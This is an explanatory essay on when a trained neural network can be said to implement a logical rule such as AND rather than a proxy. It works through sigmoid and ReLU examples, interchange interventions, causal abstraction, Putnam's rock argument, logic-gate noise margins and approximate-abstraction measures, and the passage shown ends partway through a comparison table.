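# When a trained network computes a logical rule only approximately and only on familiar inputs

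## Logical rules, graded outputs and training inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the function's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired answers. If those answers follow a logical rule, such as AND or "same as", the trained network will often match the rule on nearly every example in the set. But its outputs are usually decimals where the rule has only "true" and "false", a few answers are wrong, and it may be hard to infer from the examples what the network does with other kinds of input. Researchers disagree about whether such a network implements the rule, meaning it carries out that computation, or implements only a proxy, a different rule that gives the same or nearly the same answers on the training inputs.

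### From truth tables to sigmoid units

A logical rule is a function from true/false inputs to a true/false output. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, AND returns 1 on the input pair (1,1) and 0 on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). A truth table lists the output for every possible combination of inputs in this way. *Data-Driven Learning of Boolean Networks and Functions by Optimal Causation Entropy Principle* (2020) explains that the table for a rule with n inputs has 2^n rows and defines exactly one rule. "Both are true" and "neither is false" are therefore the same rule, because they have the same table. The table specifies the output for each input but not how to compute it.

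Each unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the perceptron, an early kind of unit, that function returns 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a perceptron with two weights of −2 and a bias of 3. The total is 3 on (0,0), 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), and −1 on (1,1), so the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. These match the outputs of NAND, the opposite of AND, and the chapter says the perceptron "implements a NAND gate". Few people would dispute that description as long as the inputs are zeros and ones.

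Perceptrons are awkward to train by small corrections because a tiny change in one weight can flip an output from 0 to 1. The sigmoid unit avoids this by replacing the step with a smooth curve. It turns the total z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 0 when z is very negative, 0.5 when z is zero, and close to 1 when z is large. Because the output is graded, reading it as true or false requires a cut-off. Usually, an output of at least 0.5 counts as true and anything lower counts as false.

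Take a sigmoid unit with two inputs, weights of 10 and 10, and a bias of −15.

| Inputs | Total | Output | Reading with a cut-off at 0.5 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −15 | 0.0000003 | false | false |
| (0,1) | −5 | 0.0067 | false | false |
| (1,0) | −5 | 0.0067 | false | false |
| (1,1) | 5 | 0.9933 | true | true |
| (2,0) | 5 | 0.9933 | true | no such row |
| (0.75,0.75) | 0 | 0.5 | exactly at the cut-off | no such row |

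The unit matches AND on all four rows of the truth table, but this depends partly on the cut-off, which is not part of the unit. With a cut-off of 0.001, the outputs on (0,1) and (1,0) also count as true, so the unit matches OR with the same weights. Still, the unit matches AND for a wide range of cut-offs, from about 0.007 to 0.993.

The last two rows of the table are harder to describe. With the cut-off at 0.5, the unit answers true whenever its two inputs add up to at least 1.5. For zeros and ones, this is the same as both inputs being true. At (2,0), the inputs add up to 2, so the unit answers true. This is wrong if 2 is a strong way of signalling "true", because AND returns false for (true, false). But if 2 is not a legitimate input, AND has no answer for the unit to get wrong. At (0.75,0.75), the output is exactly 0.5, so it counts as true only if the cut-off is "at least 0.5" rather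 than "more than 0.5". One could extend AND to fractions by taking the smaller input, which gives 0.75 here, or the product of the two, which gives 0.5625, but neither matches the unit's output. At both points the unit computes a definite value, the sigmoid of a weighted sum, but whether that has anything to do with AND is disputed.

### When the training set lacks a row

The unit above came with its weights already chosen, but training has to find weights from examples, which may not include every row of the table. Suppose the training set contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), but not (1,0). AND and the rule "copy the first input" both give false, false and true on those three rows. They differ only on (1,0), where AND gives false and copying gives true.

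One unit for the second rule has weights of 10 and 0 and a bias of −5. Its outputs on the three training rows are 0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.9933, all correct at a cut-off of 0.5. On (1,0) it outputs 0.9933, where the AND unit outputs 0.0067. Both units have perfect accuracy on the training set, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses the standard terms for partial truth tables. The unspecified rows are "don't-care" rows, and a completion is any full rule that agrees with the specified rows. (A rule that copies or reverses one input is a "dictator" function.) Each don't-care row can be true or false, so a table with k of them has 2^k completions, all of which fit the training data perfectly.

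The number of rules that fit the training data can be very large even when most of the table is known. A rule with ten inputs has 1,024 rows. If a training set covers 1,000 of them, almost 98 per cent, the other 24 can be filled in 2^24, or 16,777,216, ways. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos considers a case closer in size to real problems, a rule with 100 inputs and a million examples. The answers for the other 2^100 − 10^6 rows are unknown, and he writes that without further information, no method of guessing them beats flipping a coin. He traces this observation to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

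Training does not choose at random among the sixteen million rules that fit the data, so the chance of learning the intended rule is not simply one in sixteen million. Domingos says that very general assumptions, such as that similar examples have similar answers, are often enough for learning to go very well. Determining which of the fitting rules a network learns takes experiment and theory. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies this question for networks whose training data lack certain combinations of inputs.

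### Three gaps between a network and a rule

Arguments about whether a network "really" computes a rule tend to run together three different ways of falling short of it.

The mildest difference between the rule and the unit is in their output values. AND returns 1 on (1,1), while the sigmoid unit returns 0.9933. Larger weights shrink this difference but can't remove it, because the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1 for any finite weighted sum. Applying a cut-off to the output hides the difference, and whether that is legitimate depends on what one thinks it takes to implement a rule.

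A wrong answer on a familiar input is more serious. The sigmoid unit makes no such errors on clean zeros and ones, but suppose its inputs come from a noisy sensor, and the training set contains pairs like (0.7,0.7), where both readings stand for true, and (1,0.4), where the second stands for false. Both pairs add up to 1.4, so both give a total of −1 and an output of 0.27. The right answer is true for the first pair and false for the second, so the unit will get one of them wrong wherever the cut-off is set. We can measure how often such errors occur, as with any ordinary error rate, by running the network on more inputs of the same sort.

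The remaining gap is a lack of knowledge about unfamiliar inputs. The training distribution consists of the inputs in the training set and how often each kind occurs. An off-distribution input is one whose kind is absent from the training set or very rare in it. If (1,0) is missing from the training set, AND still defines the correct output, and the only problem is that nobody has checked the network's output. For (2,0), AND defines no output until someone extends the rule.

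A network can do well on familiar inputs and very poorly on others, so training scores alone can hide large differences between networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to label the logical relation between two English sentences (whether the first entails the second, for example), using a dataset labelled by a logical algorithm. One network was built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The other was an LSTM, an older design, and started from random weights. The BERT-based network scored 99.99 per cent on the training examples and 88.50 per cent on a deliberately hard set of new examples. The LSTM scored 99.42 per cent on the training examples and 46.32 per cent on the hard set.

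### Circuits, faithfulness and interchange interventions

More testing would have revealed the LSTM's errors. But nobody can test every input, and even a complete set of correct answers would not show how the network reaches them, which is a reason to examine its internal computations too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that two models with identical input–output behaviour may rely on radically different computations, one on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts.

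Researchers usually look inside a network for a circuit, a subset of its components and the connections between them that they claim produces a given behaviour. The survey's standard example comes from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network predicts C. One component writes information about each item into the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, another component locates that position and makes the network more likely to predict C. Together the two components carry out something very like the rule "if this item has occurred before, predict what followed it last time".

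The most common test of such a claim measures faithfulness, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes as how well a circuit preserves the model's outputs when the computation outside it is replaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues give a typical procedure in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Their task is grammatical agreement, in which the network should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The score is the size of that preference. They fix every unit outside the circuit at its average value over a dataset, so that those units no longer respond to the input sentence, and measure the score again. Faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the intact network's score, after subtracting from each the baseline score obtained when every unit is fixed. If the intact network scored 4 on average, the circuit 3.65 and the baseline 0.5, faithfulness would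 be 3.15 divided by 3.5, or 0.9. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, they found that a circuit of about 200 units gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

By this definition, faithfulness is an average over one dataset, and it compares a circuit with the network it came from, not with a rule. A circuit from the copy-the-first-input unit could be perfectly faithful and would still wrongly return true on (1,0).

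Faithfulness also leaves open what the parts of a circuit represent. To test this, researchers use the interchange intervention, in which they run a network on one input but replace part of its internal activity with the activity of the same part on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at a particular location, and then adds z. To test it, they run the network on (1,2,3) but replace the activity at that location with the activity from a run on (4,5,6). If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the network stores the sum somewhere else or doesn't store it at all.

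The same test can split networks with identical truth tables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that gives the correct answer for AND on all four rows. It has two intermediate values, one equal to 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, the other equal to 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, and it answers true if they add up to more than 1. A natural hypothesis is that the first value stands for the first input and the second value for the second. (An assignment like this, of internal activity to the variables of a simpler model, is an alignment map.)

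When the network runs on (0,1), its second intermediate value is 0.5. Suppose its first intermediate value is replaced with the one from (1,0), which is 0.45. Under the hypothesis, both inputs now register as true, so the output should be true. But the network's sum is 0.95, and it outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted result, is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. One further training step, on the swaps themselves, raised the accuracy to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers for the four inputs.

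It is unclear how to describe the network before that step. It gave the correct output for all four inputs and failed only in internal states that none of them produces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues use the term causal abstraction only when every swap comes out as predicted, and they treat a high but imperfect score as partial justification for reasoning with the simpler model instead of the network.

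Views differ on whether a network that gives a rule's answers on nearly all its training inputs implements the rule or only a proxy that agrees with it on those inputs. The strictest view is that a network implements only what it computes exactly, which for the sigmoid unit is a smooth function of a weighted sum. A more lenient view allows some error, so 0.9933 can count as 1 and a network can still implement the rule if its error rate is low enough. A third view is that a network can have a rule and sometimes fail to follow it, as someone who makes arithmetic mistakes may still be adding. A fourth view is that any claim of implementation must specify the inputs and the purpose. On this view, the unit implements AND for inputs of zero and one when its output is read at a cut-off of 0.5, but the claim does not extend to (2,0).

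## The view that a network implements only what it exactly computes

The main reason to be strict about implementation is that loose accounts make almost every claim of implementation true. If a network implements AND whenever somebody can match its states to those of an AND computation, then a rock may implement AND too, and we learn nothing about the network from the claim that it implements AND.

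### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument step by step. A finite-state automaton consists of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock implements it, we divide the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. Putnam argues that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it, so no state occurs in more than one stage. We then define "a" as being in any of the states from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "b" as being in any of the states from the other minutes. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a,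 b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same reasoning applies to any other ordinary object and any other automaton without inputs.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion by a simpler argument. According to Chalmers, Searle's example was that his wall, under the right interpretation, implements WordStar, an early word processor. In The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that "just about anything at all can be described in computational terms". He thought the title question of his *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* therefore had no clear sense.

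The same trick works on neural networks. Suppose we run an untrained network with random weights on 1,000 examples and record the activity of one layer each time. If no two records are identical, we can list the patterns that occurred when the right answer was "true", then interpret those patterns as "true" and the rest as "false". Under this interpretation, the network gives the right answer on every example, but only because we used the right answers to make the list.

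### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states on one run, and not the automaton. For "A leads to B" to hold of the rock, it must be true that if the rock were in state a, however it got there, it would go to b. But a slightly different environment at 12:01 could have sent the rock into some other state. Automata also tend to have states that don't come up on a given run. If C leads to D in the automaton, something about the rock must ensure that it would go from c to d, and Putnam's construction doesn't specify which states of the rock c and d are. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "the first, third, fifth or seventh minute" is not a natural state of a rock, because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection.

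Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's unused settings can stand for runs that never happened. Any such object implements every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a device that always outputs zero, if it has a dial and records its inputs, still counts as implementing a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

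The remedy in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) is to match a computation to a physical system part by part. In what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, one per part, and each part must correspond to a separate region of the system. The transitions must be correct for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has at least 10^1000 combinations, and each must lead to the right one of at least 10^1000 successors. Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of states would meet this requirement with a probability below one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

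The untrained network fails this test because its list of patterns provides no interpretation for a new input or for a mixture of two recorded patterns. Interchange interventions test trained networks in much the same way, since they can create combinations of internal activity that no ordinary input produces.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by retreating to the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of a given automaton. He is arguing against the idea that mental states are functional states of a computer, and in that debate it is reasonable to ask why transitions that never happen should matter. They do matter in deciding whether a network has learned AND or a proxy, because the two may differ only on inputs the network has not yet received.

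Chalmers is strict about which cases an implementation must cover, but less clearly strict about whether it can make errors. In his definition each state "reliably causes" the next, and at one point he requires the right transition in "all (or perhaps most) situations". *Computational Implementation* (2016) defends a rival account, on which a system implements a model if the model accurately describes it. This account also requires the system to move "reliably" between states as the model specifies. In both accounts, "reliably" leaves room for occasional errors.

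### An equation with no margin

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, replace that word with an equation. They describe both the network and the computation as causal models. A causal model lists some variables and gives, for each one, a function that fixes its value from the values of others. L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, such as a circuit of logic gates. The equation is

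τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

and it must hold for every intervention i in a chosen set. An intervention is a change to a model, such as holding one unit's activity at 0.5 whatever its inputs are. L_i is the network after that change, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values that its variables take when it runs. The map τ (tau) converts this list into values for the variables of H, so it is an alignment map. The map ω (omega) converts the change to the network into the matching change to H. H_ω(i) is therefore the altered circuit, and Run(H_ω(i)) is the list of values in it.

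Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give values identical to those from translating the change, making it in the circuit and running the circuit. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of maps with this property an exact transformation. Everything in H needs a counterpart in the network, but the maps can be partial, so some network activity may have no counterpart in H.

The most direct way to build such maps is to sort the network's units into groups. Each variable X of H has its own group of units, Π_X, and a map, π_X, that computes the value of X from that group's activity. Some units may belong to no group. If the maps satisfy the equation for every way of fixing the variables of H, H is a constructive abstraction of the network.

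By this definition, the unit that copies its first input and never saw (1,0) in training does not implement AND, even though its training score was perfect. Each input has its own map, so if 1 is an acceptable value for the first input and 0 for the second, the definition also covers the pair (1,0). For that pair, AND gives false and the unit gives true.

The sigmoid unit built to match AND implements it by this definition, because the cut-off at 0.5 can be part of the alignment map. An output of 0.9933 then counts as "true" rather than nearly true. A stricter definition could forbid cut-offs, but Putnam's argument didn't depend on them, so avoiding triviality is no reason to forbid them.

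### Two pairs of inputs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple circuit for this checks whether the first pair match, whether the second pair match, and then whether those two results agree.

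Their network does the task for zeros and ones, using the function ReLU(n), which returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. Call the inputs x1, x2, x3 and x4. The first layer has four units:

ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let A be the sum of the first two units and B the sum of the other two. A is 1 if the first pair differ and 0 if they match, and B does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(A − B), ReLU(B − A), A and B. The output unit gives these weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its weighted sum is

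|A − B| − 0.99(A + B)

A final ReLU turns negative sums into 0. An output of 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "unlike".

| Example input | A | B | Weighted sum | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| (0,1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | unlike |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | unlike |
| (0,1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | alike |

The paper's text gives the last two weights as 0.99 with no minus sign, which can't be right. With those weights, the sum would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would answer "unlike" on those four of the 16 possible inputs, when the right answer is "alike". It would be computing "both pairs match", a proxy that agrees with the intended rule on the other 12.

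Under the alignment map, the first pair counts as matching if the first two units in the first layer have equal activity, and the second pair counts as matching if the other two do. The map assigns no meaning to the second layer. To test the map, we run the network on (0,1,1,1), where its answer is "unlike". We then replace the activity of the third and fourth units with their activity from a run on (0,1,1,0). In the circuit, this corresponds to setting the second check to "different". Both checks are now "different", so the circuit's answer is "alike". The network's weighted sum becomes −1.98 and its output is 0, which also means "alike". The network and circuit agree after every other swap of this kind too, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

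This exactness is also fragile. On (0,1,1,0.99), A is 1 and B is 0.01, so the weighted sum is 0.99 − 0.9999, or −0.0099, and the network outputs "alike". If the 0.99 was a noisy 1, the answer should have been "unlike". An error of just over 0.005 in that input is enough to cause this mistake. By comparison, the sigmoid AND unit gives the right answer at a cut-off of 0.5 whenever each input is within 0.25 of its intended value. The ReLU network still counts as an exact implementation because its alignment map covers only inputs of zero and one. The strict view therefore requires a network to make no errors on the inputs its map covers, but doesn't specify which inputs those must be.

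### Redescribing the network

In trained networks, the circuit's variables rarely correspond so neatly to groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, researchers could not find groups of units that matched the circuit's variables. They found a match only after rotating the space of activity in a hidden layer, so that each variable corresponded to a direction in that space instead of a set of units. The definition therefore allows for a translation, which redescribes the network in new variables using a one-to-one function, so that no information is lost. A network implements H if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, which they call an "abstraction-under-translation".

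The tiny AND network that failed six of its 32 swaps shows what a translation can do. Each of its two intermediate values was a mixture of both inputs, but two new variables recover the inputs exactly:

(0.5 × first value − 0.05 × second value) / 0.2225 = first input

(0.45 × second value − 0.05 × first value) / 0.2225 = second input

Every swap in these variables gives the predicted result, without further training. The earlier failures were evidence against one alignment map, not against the network.

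A translation can also supply a variable that the circuit never computes separately. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether the first pair match, then works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, without separately checking the second pair. The first result and the final answer together determine whether the second pair match, so a translation can supply the missing variable, and the circuit then counts as implementing the three-step version that checks both pairs separately. If every translation were allowed, then under mild conditions every network would implement every algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations.

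### The exception built in

Suppose the two-pairs task uses 100 different shapes. A trained network solves every problem correctly except those whose second pair is shape 17 followed by shape 42. For that pair, its internal state is the one it normally has for two identical shapes. If all problems are equally likely, it gets one in 10,000 wrong.

Geiger and colleagues consider a case of this kind and point out that a variant of the three-step circuit fits the network perfectly. In that variant, the second check returns "same" for identical shapes and also for 17 followed by 42. By their definition, the network strictly speaking implements this variant and not the simpler circuit, although it is natural to say that it implements the simpler circuit and misrepresents one pair.

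There are good reasons to hold this view. The circuit with the exception correctly predicts what the network does on shapes 17 and 42, and the simpler circuit does not. The view also doesn't require anyone to decide how many errors are too many, because it applies equally to a network that is wrong once in 10,000 problems and one that is wrong once in four.

On this view, the network never makes a mistake by the standard of the rule it implements, because that rule counts whatever the network outputs as correct. This makes it awkward to say that parts of the network represent things. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation: a part carries information about something, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent that thing. In the circuit with the exception, the second check can still go wrong if an experimenter forces it to "different" while the shapes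 match, but not when the network runs undisturbed, since "same" now covers 17 followed by 42. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation by intermediate parts seems to require preferring some less accurate descriptions of a network to more accurate ones.

A strict theorist can reply that the standard for a mistake comes from outside the network. The people who labelled the data wanted "different" for shapes 17 and 42, so the network's answer is wrong by their labels, whatever rule it implements. This reply seems adequate for outputs but is less convincing for internal states, because nobody labelled those.

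### Whether logic gates compute AND

Ordinary hardware poses a harder problem for this view. Voltages in a real AND gate vary, and faults occasionally make a gate give the wrong output. If implementing a function allows no departures from it, it seems that no gate anyone has built implements AND. A definition with that result arguably doesn't match what people mean by "implement."

The alignment map can handle varying voltages by assigning one range to 0 and another to 1, just as it assigned outputs above a cut-off to "true".

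Faults are harder to handle. Chalmers says that small changes would extend his account to probabilistic automata, so one could say that a gate with a fault rate of one in a billion exactly implements a device that gives AND's answer the rest of the time. But this again builds the exception into what the gate is said to implement, which means that the gate doesn't implement AND.

A better reply starts from Geiger and colleagues' view that implementation is a relation between two mathematical models, and that any precise claim about a physical object has to begin with a model of that object. The engineer's model of the gate implements AND exactly, and a fault means that the chip departed from the model. The network's error on shapes 17 and 42, however, belongs to the mathematical function that the trained weights define, so it recurs every time someone runs the network on that pair. A strict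 theorist can therefore say that gates compute AND, at least under their usual model, and still deny that the nearly perfect network implements the simple circuit. But modelling a chip already involves approximation, and a critic can fairly ask why approximation is acceptable between chip and model but not between network and rule.

Kirchhoff takes a stricter position in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, arguing that no physical system can implement a computation whose formal description is an idealisation. His example is the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a formula that some neuroscientists say the nervous system computes. It assumes infinitely precise numbers and a curve that extends forever, and no computer can store either. Maley had objected that on this view nothing physical computes anything. Kirchhoff denies that this follows, because a computer can still compute the formula to any finite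 precision. But finite precision allows some error, so his answer relies on a tolerance that a fully strict view would rule out. Chalmers makes a similar concession when he says that noise leaves continuous computations "only approximately implemented" in practice.

The remaining reply is that explanation can be approximate but implementation cannot. On this view, a network either implements the simple circuit or does not, and the network that errs on shapes 17 and 42 does not. The simple circuit may still explain that network better than the exact circuit does. Geiger and colleagues treat this as the familiar problem in the philosophy of science of when an approximation explains more than an accurate description. They suggest that the simple circuit might do so if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, or if simpler algorithms generally give better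 predictions.

This division is coherent, but researchers who study trained networks have not kept to it. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues required the network and the model to agree on every pair of inputs, then concluded that their BERT-based network "partially" realised the model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, include "graded faithfulness" among the concepts their theory makes precise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability work on large networks as aiming, in practice, for approximate causal abstraction. A strict theorist can accept these findings by reading "partially implements" as "has a useful but inexact description". But then few interesting claims about large networks are claims about implementation, and researchers still have to decide how inexact a useful description can be.

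## The view that implementation allows a tolerance

Engineers can say that an electronic AND gate computes AND, even though its output voltage varies, because they decided in advance which variations matter. On the tolerance view, a neural network likewise implements a rule if it stays close enough to the rule, provided that somebody has said what "close enough" means.

### Voltage bands and noise margins

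A gate is an analogue device whose output voltage varies smoothly with its input voltages, and also with temperature and manufacturing differences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) first shows what goes wrong when a circuit uses such voltages directly. Suppose a voltage V between 0 and 1 represents the brightness of a point in an image. Some blocks of the circuit copy V, and others invert it to 1 − V. With an even number of inverting blocks, the output should match the original image, but it is blurred because every block adds a small error and the errors accumulate. Later blocks can't remove these errors, because V plus a small error is also the correct voltage for a slightly different image.

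The remedy is to let voltages stand for only two values. Engineers set two limits with a forbidden zone between them. A voltage below the lower limit means 0, and a voltage above the upper limit means 1. For an input in the forbidden zone, the device may do anything, even behave inconsistently. A single cut-off, which is the usual way to read a sigmoid unit, would be simpler, but engineers reject it because telling which side of the cut-off a nearby voltage falls on takes expensive, precise components.

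If a gate's output is just inside the band for 0, a little electrical noise on the wire can still push it into the forbidden zone before it reaches the next gate. Outputs therefore have to meet tighter limits than inputs, and the gap between the two limits is the noise margin. The MIT CSAIL lecture slide *Recap* defines the noise margin for a 0 as the highest voltage that the next gate must accept as 0 minus the highest voltage that a gate may output as 0.

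The SN74HC08 is a commercial AND gate chip. Its input limits below come from Texas Instruments' *SN54HC08, SN54HC08-SP, SN74HC08* (2025), and its output limits come from Texas Instruments' *SN54HC08, SN74HC08* (2025). Both sets of limits are for a 4.5-volt supply. The heavier load is a current of 4 milliamps, at temperatures from −40 to 85°C.

| Value | Input limit | Output limit, very light load | Noise margin | Output limit, heavier load | Noise margin |
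|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1.35 V | at most 0.1 V | 1.25 V | at most 0.33 V | 1.02 V |
| 1 | at least 3.15 V | at least 4.4 V | 1.25 V | at least 3.84 V | 0.69 V |

Under the very light load, noise can add 1.25 volts to a 0 and the next gate of the same type will still treat it as a 0. These limits don't specify the output for an input of 2 volts.

The gate also reduces noise in its signals. If one input is a clear 1 and the other is a noisy 0 at 1.3 volts, the output is at most 0.1 volts. Engineers can therefore connect such gates in long chains without the blurring that ruined the image. To reduce noise this way, a gate has to amplify. As its second input rises by 1.8 volts, from 1.35 to 3.15, its output must rise by at least 4.3 volts, so somewhere in the forbidden zone the output must change more than twice as fast as the input.

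### Errors that add up

Noise within the margins never produces a wrong answer, but parts sometimes fail outright. Suppose a computation has twenty steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. With a hundred steps, it is about 37 per cent. An error rate that seems tolerable for a single step may be far too high for a long computation.

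One solution is to run three copies of each step and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If each copy independently errs 1 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Twenty such steps would all be right about 99.4 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes a perfect voter, and a voter made from the same unreliable parts will make mistakes too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η (eta), and the voter reverses its own answer with probability ε (epsilon). The probability that the vote comes out wrong is

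η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε and η are both 1 per cent, η′ is 1.03 per cent. Voting keeps errors from accumulating, although the result is no more reliable than the voter. If every later stage also votes over three independent copies, the error rate stays at about 1.03 per cent however many stages there are.

This works only if the voters are reliable enough, which in this simple arrangement means an ε below one in six. Repeated voting then holds the error rate at some level below a half. If ε is above one in six, the error rate climbs with each stage towards a half, which is no better than a coin flip.

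This lends some support to the tolerance view, because a machine can compute a rule dependably even when all its parts are unreliable, so it would be odd to insist on perfect parts. But the calculation depends on the copies failing independently. The network from the two-pairs task always treats shape 17 followed by shape 42 as a match. Three copies with the same weights would all make this mistake, so a vote among them would not correct it. Separately trained networks might do better, but only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

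### Commuting to within epsilon

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, build a tolerance into a general definition of computing. Their example is a computer that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. There are two routes to an answer. One stays within mathematics and gives 11. The other goes through the machine: encode the two numbers as voltages, let the machine run, and read the final voltages as a number. A diagram of the two routes "commutes" if both lead to the same answer. If A is the mathematical result and B is the result read from the machine, exact commuting means that A = B. Horsman and colleagues start from experimental science, where they think a looser condition is enough:

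|A − B| < ε

They contrast this with an account by Ladyman and colleagues that requires exact agreement, which they consider stricter than scientific practice. How small ε must be depends on the context. An undergraduate measuring a well-studied device for an assignment will probably accept a looser match than a team testing whether it has found the Higgs boson.

Closeness is only one of their conditions. A computer also needs a way to encode inputs and decode outputs, at least one basic operation, and a well-tested theory of how the device works. These conditions seem to exclude Putnam's rock, since nobody knows how to put a rock into the state that stands for a chosen input. The theory has to justify confidence that the diagram will commute in untried cases, at least within the intended use. This is demanding for a trained network because, although its weights are fully known, a high score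 on familiar inputs doesn't explain why it should match AND on others.

In the later paper *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) call ε "problem-dependent" and require agreement only for the computations that the user wants. They also distinguish two responses to a mismatch: a scientist whose model does not match a physical system corrects the model, while an engineer whose computer does not match the intended computation corrects the computer. Both responses make sense for the network that errs on shapes 17 and 42. Someone trying to understand the network should add the exception to the description, in line with the strict view. Someone who wanted a network that compares shapes should retrain it.

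A tolerance ε allows for small errors in a network's raw output, such as the sigmoid unit's 0.9933, which is within 0.01 of the correct value of 1. Once a cut-off turns the output into a yes-or-no answer, its distance from the correct value is either 0 or 1, so any ε below 1 requires the right answer. The network's mistake on shapes 17 and 42 therefore fails the test. A definition that allows this mistake has to be based on how often errors occur as well as how large they are.

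### Worst cases and averages

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give several definitions, some of which do this. They start with an exact condition much like the equation in the previous section, with L again for the network and H for the circuit, and measure how badly a pair of models fails it. Their condition also involves a context u, a setting of everything determined outside the model. For a context u and an intervention i, D(u, i) is the distance between the two results that the exact condition requires to be identical.

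Their first definition uses the largest distance:

max over all u and all allowed i of D(u, i)

H is an approximate abstraction of L, with tolerance α (alpha), if this number is at most α. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact. (There may be several ways to match the contexts of L to those of H, and the definition uses the best one.)

If some contexts are more common than others, we may care more about the average. The second definition weights each context by its probability, Pr(u), but still takes the worst intervention:

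max over all allowed i of Σ Pr(u) D(u, i), summed over u

A third option suits people who can accept many small errors but not serious ones. It sets a threshold β (beta) and measures the probability, again for the worst intervention, that the distance is at least β.

A single high-level intervention can often be carried out in many low-level ways. Somebody could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't usually mean that when they set a thermostat. Beckers and colleagues' last definition therefore also averages the error over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and still takes the largest of these averages across the high-level interventions.

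These choices can reverse a comparison between two networks. For the sigmoid AND unit, let the distance be the gap between its output and the correct 0 or 1, with the four rows of the truth table equally likely. For the shapes network, let the distance be 1 if any variable's value differs from its value in the simple circuit, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that all its problems are equally likely and that interventions are allowed only on the two internal checks.

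| Measure | Sigmoid AND unit | Shapes network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | 0.0067 | 1 |
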